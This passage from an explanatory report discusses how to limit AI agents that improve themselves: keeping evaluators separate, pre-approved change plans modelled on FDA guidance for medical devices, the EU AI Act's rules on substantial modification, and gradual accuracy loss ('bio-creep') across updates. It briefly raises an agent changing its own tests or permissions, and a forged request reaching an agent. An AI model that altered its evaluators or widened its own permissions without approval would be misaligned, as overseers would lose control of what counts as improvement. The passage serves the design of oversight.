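This separation limits how far an agent can improve itself without people, because it can get better at its work but someone else has to decide what counts as better. Gong and colleagues recommend requiring more evidence for changes to evaluators and shared components than for isolated changes, so most ordinary updates needn't wait for a senior person.

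### Approving a range of changes in advance

A person can reduce these delays by approving a defined range of changes before the agent needs them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this for medical devices that use AI. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application to sell a device. As Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) explains, the manufacturer can then make the authorized changes without submitting a new application.

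The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), issued in August 2025. It follows a version from December 2024. According to Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, a plan should have three parts:

- a description of the planned changes
- the method for developing, testing and introducing them
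- an assessment of their effects

Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the FDA's guidance also explains when a change still requires a new application.

The developer of an ordinary AI agent could borrow this format. A plan might let the agent reword its instructions and update its existing tool definitions if each change passes a replay of 200 stored tasks. New tools, wider permissions and changes to the tests would still need individual approval. In the online shop, the plan could have let the agent adopt a new token format if the payment provider had published it through a verified channel. The agent could then have repaired the first order without waiting, and a forged request would still have gone to a person.

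The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to carry out a conformity assessment before selling them. This assessment checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. Article 43 requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3 defines this as a change that the provider didn't foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

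Article 43 has a specific rule for systems that continue to learn after they go on sale. A change to such a system or its performance doesn't count as a substantial modification if the provider had already determined it at the initial assessment and described it in the technical documentation. A general statement that the agent may improve itself probably wouldn't meet this condition. Under Article 25, another company that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's obligations. A business that lets a purchased agent redesign itself could therefore become responsible for assessing it.

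The Act as adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk systems, and 2 August 2027 for AI in products that already need safety assessments under other EU laws. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. Providers can check the latest consolidated text to see which dates apply to them. Many coding agents aren't high-risk under the Act, so these rules don't cover them.

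Advance approval keeps adaptation quick only for changes that somebody foresaw. Under a narrow plan, the fix for an unexpected fault still has to wait for review, while a broad plan may lead the approver to authorize changes without understanding their combined effects.

Small losses can also build up within an approved plan. Wu and colleagues cite work by Jean Feng, Scott Emerson and Noah Simon (2021) on "bio-creep" in medical software, which can occur when each new version only has to be nearly as good as the one before. If each update may lose up to 1 percentage point of accuracy, ten updates could lose 10 points without failing a test. To prevent this, a plan can require that each new version be compared with both the previous version and the one people originally approved, and that a new review take place once the total loss reaches a fixed limit.
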